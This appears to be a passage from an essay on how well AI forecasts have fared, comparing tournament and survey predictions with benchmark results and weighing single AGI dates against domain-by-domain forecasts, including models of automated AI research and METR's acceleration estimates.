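People who made longer-range forecasts in 2022 did much worse. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the AI results that occurred.

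| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

On the logarithmic score, where lower is better, the experts scored 2.5 for their forecast of the Olympiad result and the superforecasters scored 3.8. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.7.

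The superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, but the superforecasters' general skill didn't help them with AI. They weren't pessimistic about every technology, and they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. Their median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

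Across all the questions, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended current trends, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but there was no evidence that the median beat the trend-extending algorithm.

In an earlier contest, forecasters badly underestimated progress in mathematics. In 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters to predict the best score on the MATH benchmark in June 2022. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they predicted 12.7%, and that many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model reached about 50%.

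Language models produced all four of the tournament's AI results, so these don't amount to four independent misses.

### Checking the researchers' dates for separate tasks

AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers cover a much wider range of tasks. The table compares the median forecasts for eight of these tasks with what happened. The 2016 and 2022 medians come from Asterisk, and the 2023 medians come from Grace and colleagues.

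| Task | Median date, with year of survey | Best evidence of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 (2016), 2027 (2022) | ChatGPT, 2022 |
| Write a history essay that gets high marks at school | 2023 (2016), 2025 (2022) | ChatGPT or Microsoft's Bing, 2022 to 2023; disputed |
| Write clear Python code for a sorting method | 2026 (2016), 2025 (2022) | OpenAI's Codex, 2021; disputed |
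| Build a website that takes payments | 2028 (2023) | Probably arrived, since AI can finish software tasks that take people a week |
| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top journals | 2066 (2016), 2037 (2022), 2045 (2023) | Proofs of open questions, 2026; disputed |
| Solve a famous unsolved problem in mathematics | 2050 (2023) | Navier–Stokes problem, September 2026; credit disputed |
| Fold laundry as well as a clothing shop's staff | 2021 (2016), 2027 (2022) | No confirmed case at their speed |
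| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 (2016), 2027 (2022) | No confirmed case |

The disputes are mostly about how strictly to read the question. Asterisk judged that ChatGPT met the standard for the history essay. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, a blog post from February 2023, at first disagreed, partly because a teacher had given two of ChatGPT's essays 9 out of 20 or lower. The author later agreed that Bing's chatbot probably met the standard. For the sorting program, researchers were told to suppose that the system received only a description of a sorted list and some examples. Codex's training data included sorting programs, and reviewers disagreed about whether that broke the rule.

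In mathematics, to meet the standard for publishable theorems, AI must think of the theorems as well as prove them. Most of the celebrated results of 2026 answered questions that people had already posed. To meet the standard for a famous problem, AI only has to solve one from a list without further human input. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the result counts, it came 24 years before the researchers' median forecast.

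### Why the 2016 survey looked better than the 2022 one

In early 2023 the forecasts from 2016 looked impressive. By the blog post's count, AI had reached 10 of the 32 tasks, and the researchers had expected about nine by then. Their Brier score was 0.21, better than the 0.25 they would have got by giving every task a 50% chance. Asterisk, which judged the tasks slightly differently, found that six of the forecast dates were too early and six too late.

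Asterisk judged the 2022 survey, which asked about the same tasks, much more harshly. AI achieved nine tasks earlier than the median forecast date and none later. The surveyed researchers had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. They also expected AI to take until 2027 to win at poker, although it had already done so in 2019.

The typical forecast date moved three years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Asterisk suggests that the researchers were giving the number of years that sounded right for an easy, medium or hard task, whatever the year. That habit produced good dates in 2016 but poor ones in 2022, when the tasks that sounded medium-hard were months away. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar habit in forecasts of AGI, which experts have tended to put 15 to 25 years away whenever they were asked.

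### Where AI arrived late

Forecasters have also expected too much of AI. Sarma and colleagues note that the field's most visible early predictions underestimated how hard perception and common sense would be. In the 2016 survey, the forecasts that were most clearly too early, besides laundry, were about games. The surveyed researchers were 90% sure that AI would beat the best players at Angry Birds within six years, but it hadn't done so by mid-2023. In StarCraft II, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat 99.8% of human players in 2019 but not the very best, and the median forecast date for beating them passed soon afterwards.

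These forecasts may still have been right. The researchers were predicting when a task would be feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could get an AI to do it within a year if it chose to, and probably no laboratory has made a serious attempt at Angry Birds. An AI doing a task proves that the task is feasible, but a task that no AI has done may be feasible too. It is therefore much easier to show that a forecast was too late than that it was too early, so the surveys probably make researchers look more cautious than they were.

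### Early results from LEAP

LEAP, the panel of experts and superforecasters that began in 2025, has few results so far, and most suggest that its members were too cautious. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, in April and May 2026 the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. METR had already published a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. If the 50% horizon is now 40 hours, METR's average slope puts the 80% horizon at about eight hours. This rough estimate is more than twice either forecast, and the experts didn't expect that level until 2030.

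LEAP participants also predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting ability. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

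Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes in *Not So Fast* that AI models now forecast as well as people. It hasn't found them to be as good in its work for clients, though it admits that its sample is small. It also pointed out that professional forecasters had beaten AI by a wide margin in Metaculus' contests. That margin has since almost disappeared. Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that the latest comparison ended in a statistical tie.

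### Do the errors go in the same direction?

AI results in writing, code and mathematics have mostly exceeded forecasts. All four of the tournament's AI results were higher than forecasters expected, and so were most of the results that researchers, Cotra and LEAP's members tried to predict for 2026. The AI Digest survey is the main exception. Its respondents expected unusually fast progress, and their benchmark forecasts were only slightly too low on average.

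No single adjustment across all domains would have fixed the forecasts. The blog post on the 2016 survey recalculated the researchers' Brier score with every predicted wait made 1.5 times longer, and again with every wait made 1.5 times shorter. The score worsened from 0.21 to 0.26 with the longer waits and to 0.29 with the shorter ones. Text and code had progressed faster than the researchers expected, and games and robotics more slowly, so moving every date in the same direction improved some forecasts and made others worse.

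### Did forecasters get the order right?

The evidence is mixed on whether researchers can predict the order in which AI will achieve tasks. In the blog post, randomly shuffling the 2016 dates among the tasks raised the Brier score to 0.31, so the researchers seem to have known something about which tasks would come first. But this was a single shuffle of 32 tasks. For the 2022 survey, Asterisk found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon researchers expected a task to be achieved and whether AI achieved it. Most of the 2022 dates fell between 2024 and 2032, which left little difference between tasks to get right.

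AI Digest's respondents correctly predicted the order of the final scores on the four percentage benchmarks, except that they reversed Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. Ranking the benchmarks by their starting scores would have been equally accurate.

The most striking error is in the predicted order of mathematics and housework. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to fold laundry about 45 years before it could routinely prove publishable theorems. If the AI proofs of 2026 meet that standard, AI reached it before it could fold laundry.

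### Have separate dates been more accurate than a single date?

No known study has directly compared single-date forecasts with forecasts by domain. The closest evidence is on whether people's single dates are related to how accurately they forecast separate domains, and so far it shows no clear relationship. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks.

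AI Digest's respondents were about right on benchmarks, and those who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) later were just as accurate as those who expected it sooner. The benchmark scores therefore don't show which group has the better date for HLMI. This weakens an argument raised by the AI Futures Project, that on a naive reading, the respondents' accuracy on benchmarks suggests AI is on track for HLMI in 2030, their median date.

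Researchers' overall dates also seem to move separately from their dates for particular tasks. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues found that the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the average task moved only one year earlier and 11 of the 32 repeated tasks moved later. The dates needn't have moved together, because HLMI includes many tasks that weren't on the list. Still, the HLMI date alone would suggest a much larger change than researchers made to their task forecasts.

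## When is a single date still the better question?

A single date is the better question if one capability will bring most of the others soon after it, or if a decision depends on AI as a whole. The usual candidate is AI research. If AI could do that research without people, it could repair its own weaknesses, and the dates for law, medicine and fiction might fall so close together that separate forecasts would add little. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues report that some observers expect automated research to accelerate AI rapidly, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing tools.

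### How automated research could bunch the dates

The AI Futures Project, a research group, relies heavily on this argument. In its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI went from fully automated coding to superintelligence within one year (Lifland and Kokotajlo, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the calculations behind that scenario with a model of several milestones.

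| Milestone | Standard |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Could replace an AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Could replace all of its human researchers |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Is twice as far ahead of the best humans as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

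The model first estimates when AI will automate coding. Automated coding lets a company run experiments faster, but people still choose them. In the second stage, AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers.

The speed of the third stage depends on whether each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the one before. Let b be the ratio between the lengths of successive doublings. If the first takes d months, n doublings take

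d × (1 − bⁿ) / (1 − b)

months. With d at six months and b at 0.7, ten doublings take 19 months. With b at 1.2, they take 13 years. Better research taste pushes b down, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas pushes it up. In December 2025, the model's central estimate was 1.2 if research taste alone drove progress, but b was below 1 in 38% of the simulations. The model also includes growth in computing power, which makes progress faster than these figures suggest.

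Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, estimated a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within one year after the automated coder and a 60% chance that it would arrive within three. The argument for a single date therefore depends on a forecast of several dates and the gaps between them.

A simple calculation shows how small the gaps need to be. Let R be the date when AI automates its own research, and Gᵢ the further wait until AI arrives in domain i, so that Tᵢ = R + Gᵢ. If the wait doesn't depend on R, then

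Var(Tᵢ) = Var(R) + Var(Gᵢ).

Suppose the standard deviation of R is five years. If the wait for legal work has a standard deviation of one year, uncertainty about R accounts for 96% of the variance in the date for legal work (25/26). If the wait for household robots has a standard deviation of five years, uncertainty about R accounts for only half of the variance in their date. A forecast of R alone would then be enough for a law firm, but a maker of household robots would also need a forecast of the wait.

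In the AI Futures Project's model, the wait depends on the date. Only 17% of all simulations had a b below 0.7, but the share was about 35% among those in which AI surpassed human coders in 2027, so early automation tends to bring the later milestones closer together. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the model's creators, doubts this because companies will have far more computing power if automation comes late, and the remaining steps could then be very quick.

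### What could hold the process back

Sceptics reply that the slowest part of the work limits the whole. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and the rest must follow in sequence at its old speed, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. In the discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR, a reader applies this to programming. If half of researchers' time goes on work other than coding, and that work can't go faster, then even instant coding can't more than double their output. With coding at 90% of the time, the limit would be tenfold.

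Experiments are one such limit, because they need computing power as well as people to design them, and physical work is another. The AI Futures Project doesn't model the automation of chip design and manufacture, and it converts skill at AI research into general ability only "very roughly". Its last two milestones cover cognitive tasks, so even an accurate forecast of them would leave out driving in snow and doing laundry.

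The group thinks its model puts the later milestones too late because it leaves out hardware, and AI could also help design and build chips. Brendan Halstead, who works on the model, shortened its longest waits for this reason. He also gave a 25% chance that unknown steps that must happen one after another would make the wait between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI at least six months.

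The first date in the series depends heavily on the model's assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters, while METR's alternative has eight. One of the 33 controls whether growth in time horizons speeds up, and changing it could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

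In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reduced its reliance on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. In Kokotajlo's central estimate, AI made programmers twice as fast, and an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. He estimated that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. All three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is modest support for the forecast, because the same people chose the parameters for each method, though they say they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

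### Evidence from Anthropic and Google

The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

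The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Outsiders can't check most of the argument because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

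Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how much bottlenecks reduce the benefit of faster work. Suppose half of normal progress comes from more computing power for training and half from better methods. To double total progress without faster growth in computing power, methods have to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and if it matters as much as their labour, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour. New ideas also run out faster, which raises the requirement. Allowing for uncertainty at each step, Cotra estimates that AI has made researchers about ten times as fast, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report. Bottlenecks therefore cancel most of the gain in labour, but overall progress has still roughly doubled if METR is right.

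Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November 2026 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This is weaker evidence than METR's report because Kavukcuoglu was describing his own lab, while METR's staff were outsiders who examined internal data.

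METR's report influenced the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts more than any other source. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that, because of AI, progress at Anthropic is now 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down. Their estimates for the superhuman researcher range from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method.

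None of this shows that arrival dates in different domains are getting closer together. If progress doubled its pace in every domain, the gaps between arrivals would halve, but if it sped up only in software and mathematics, the gaps between those domains and the rest would widen. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so we can't use it to tell which is happening. Yang and colleagues found a recent acceleration in simulated robotics, which is some evidence that the dates are getting closer, but it needs confirmation on real robots.

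### One scale instead of a list

A scale of general capability is a compromise between forecasting one date and forecasting many. Richard Ngo's t-AGI scale ranks systems by the longest time limit at which they beat human experts on most cognitive tasks. A one-minute AGI would beat experts at answering questions about a short passage, a one-hour AGI at sitting exams and writing short articles, and a one-month AGI at supervising large projects. A one-year AGI would beat them at nearly everything, because people can usually divide longer projects into parts. A forecaster can give a date for each level, so the scale shows progress before the final milestone.

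Ngo chose time as his scale because staying coherent over a long task is hard even for people. Training AI on long tasks also takes more computing power and calendar time. He would extend the scale to groups of people, and thinks of superintelligence as a system that beats eight billion people working together for a year.

Ho (2025) asks in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* why AI hadn't automated emails that take people a few minutes when its time horizon on METR's tasks was already an hour. This is partly because horizons differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. A similar analysis of chess would have given early 1990s AI a horizon of hours or days, although converting chess ratings to time is speculative. On OSWorld's computer tasks, which took people about two minutes, the best systems scored a little over 40% and people scored about 73%. Yet AI could quickly find information in texts that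 would take most people days to read.

Ho gives two further reasons. Horizons are much shorter when AI has to succeed nearly every time, and AI also lacks context. For example, it can write a polite follow-up to a conversation, but it may have no information about what the two people said or what the sender wants.

METR's horizon covers mainly software, whereas a t-AGI has to beat experts at most cognitive tasks, so Ho's objection applies most directly to people who treat METR's horizon as a measure of t-AGI. But the variation between tasks is also a problem for t-AGI itself, because "most tasks" makes it a kind of median. Suppose a system can beat experts who have up to one minute in one kind of work, and up to 30 minutes, two hours, eight hours and 40 hours in four others. If all five count equally, the system is a two-hour AGI, because it beats experts who have two hours in three of the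 five. Raising its weakest horizon from one minute to one hour wouldn't change its level, though it might transform that kind of work.

Supporters of a scale can answer that a fixed adjustment for each domain would solve this. In a comment on Ho's essay, Kwa predicted that benchmarks closer to real economic work would be harder by a constant factor but improve at similar rates. If so, one scale and one adjustment per domain would produce the whole list of dates. METR's later figures fit this prediction for computer use but not for Tesla's driving software, which was improving several times more slowly. Ngo also supplemented the scale with separate predictions for the end of 2025. He expected AI to review papers better than most peer reviewers by then, but he expected the best people to still be better at writing novels and at manual work.

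### Easier to compare, trade on and remember

A single date is easy to remember, and it lets people compare forecasters across decades and notice when a forecast changes. According to the AI Futures Project, Ray Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that human-level AI will arrive by 2029, and Shane Legg has said since 2001 that it has a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. The group thinks forecasts like these, which compare computers with the brain, have a surprisingly good record. But Hans Moravec's first date, 2010, was wrong, and Kurzweil's and Legg's dates haven't arrived yet. "Human-level" can also mean different things to different people, and the group has largely replaced "AGI" with defined milestones.

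A single question also attracts more traders. After Ngo published his separate predictions, a reader set up prediction markets on them and reported that none had much liquidity, meaning few people were willing to trade. Market prices carry little information when hardly anyone trades. Organisers could address this by asking about three or four important domains instead of 30.

A list of dates for different domains makes it easier to claim success afterwards than a single date does. Suppose a forecaster has a 20% chance of being right to within a year in each of ten domains. If the results are independent, there is a 62% chance of at least two successes, and the forecaster can mention only those. Even an honest assessment depends on how the assessor groups the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI progress in 2025 had run at 58% to 66% of the pace in *AI 2027* when they averaged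 over categories of prediction, but at 75% to 84% when they averaged over individual predictions. By August 2026 they put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. Fixing the domains, weights and scoring rule in advance would prevent most of these problems.

A stronger objection to lists is that they favour whatever is easy to measure. Someone who forecasts general AI can take account of judgement, trust and tacit knowledge, which benchmarks mostly miss. A list can cover these if it uses human judges, but the judging costs money and people will argue about it. Nobody can test a single-date forecast, however, until the date arrives. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but asks for more precise terms. It also asks for intermediate predictions that people could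 check sooner, and these would form a list.

### Which decisions need which forecast

A safety rule that responds to one capability needs a forecast for that capability. Anthropic's policy, for example, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it when capabilities improve twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, plausibly because of AI's contribution. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra reads METR's report as evidence that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed an early warning threshold. A company that timed its safeguards to the arrival of general AI would have been late. Google's model safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) likewise assesses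 chemical, biological and nuclear risks separately from cybersecurity.

A government that wants to retrain software engineers needs a date for their occupation. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A two-year retraining programme starting in autumn 2026 would finish about a year before the first date but a few months after the second. A government that relied on LEAP's median of 2050 for general AI would see no hurry. However, the automated coder only has to replace engineers at an AI company, and a hospital or a bank might keep its own engineers for years longer. The government should therefore ask when employers in general will stop hiring engineers, which is a question about deployment.

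A single date is more useful than separate dates for each domain to governments negotiating limits on AI that outperforms people across white-collar work. An agreement would apply to general systems regardless of the order in which they gained their skills, so the negotiators mainly need to know how long they have. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and their forecasts assume that nobody slows AI down. That assumption suits people deciding whether to slow it down, because they need to know what will happen if they don't. Someone planning a pension would also have to consider the chance that governments succeed. The negotiators should pay most attention to the early end of the forecast range, since a treaty that takes three years to agree would be too late if AI reached that level in two.
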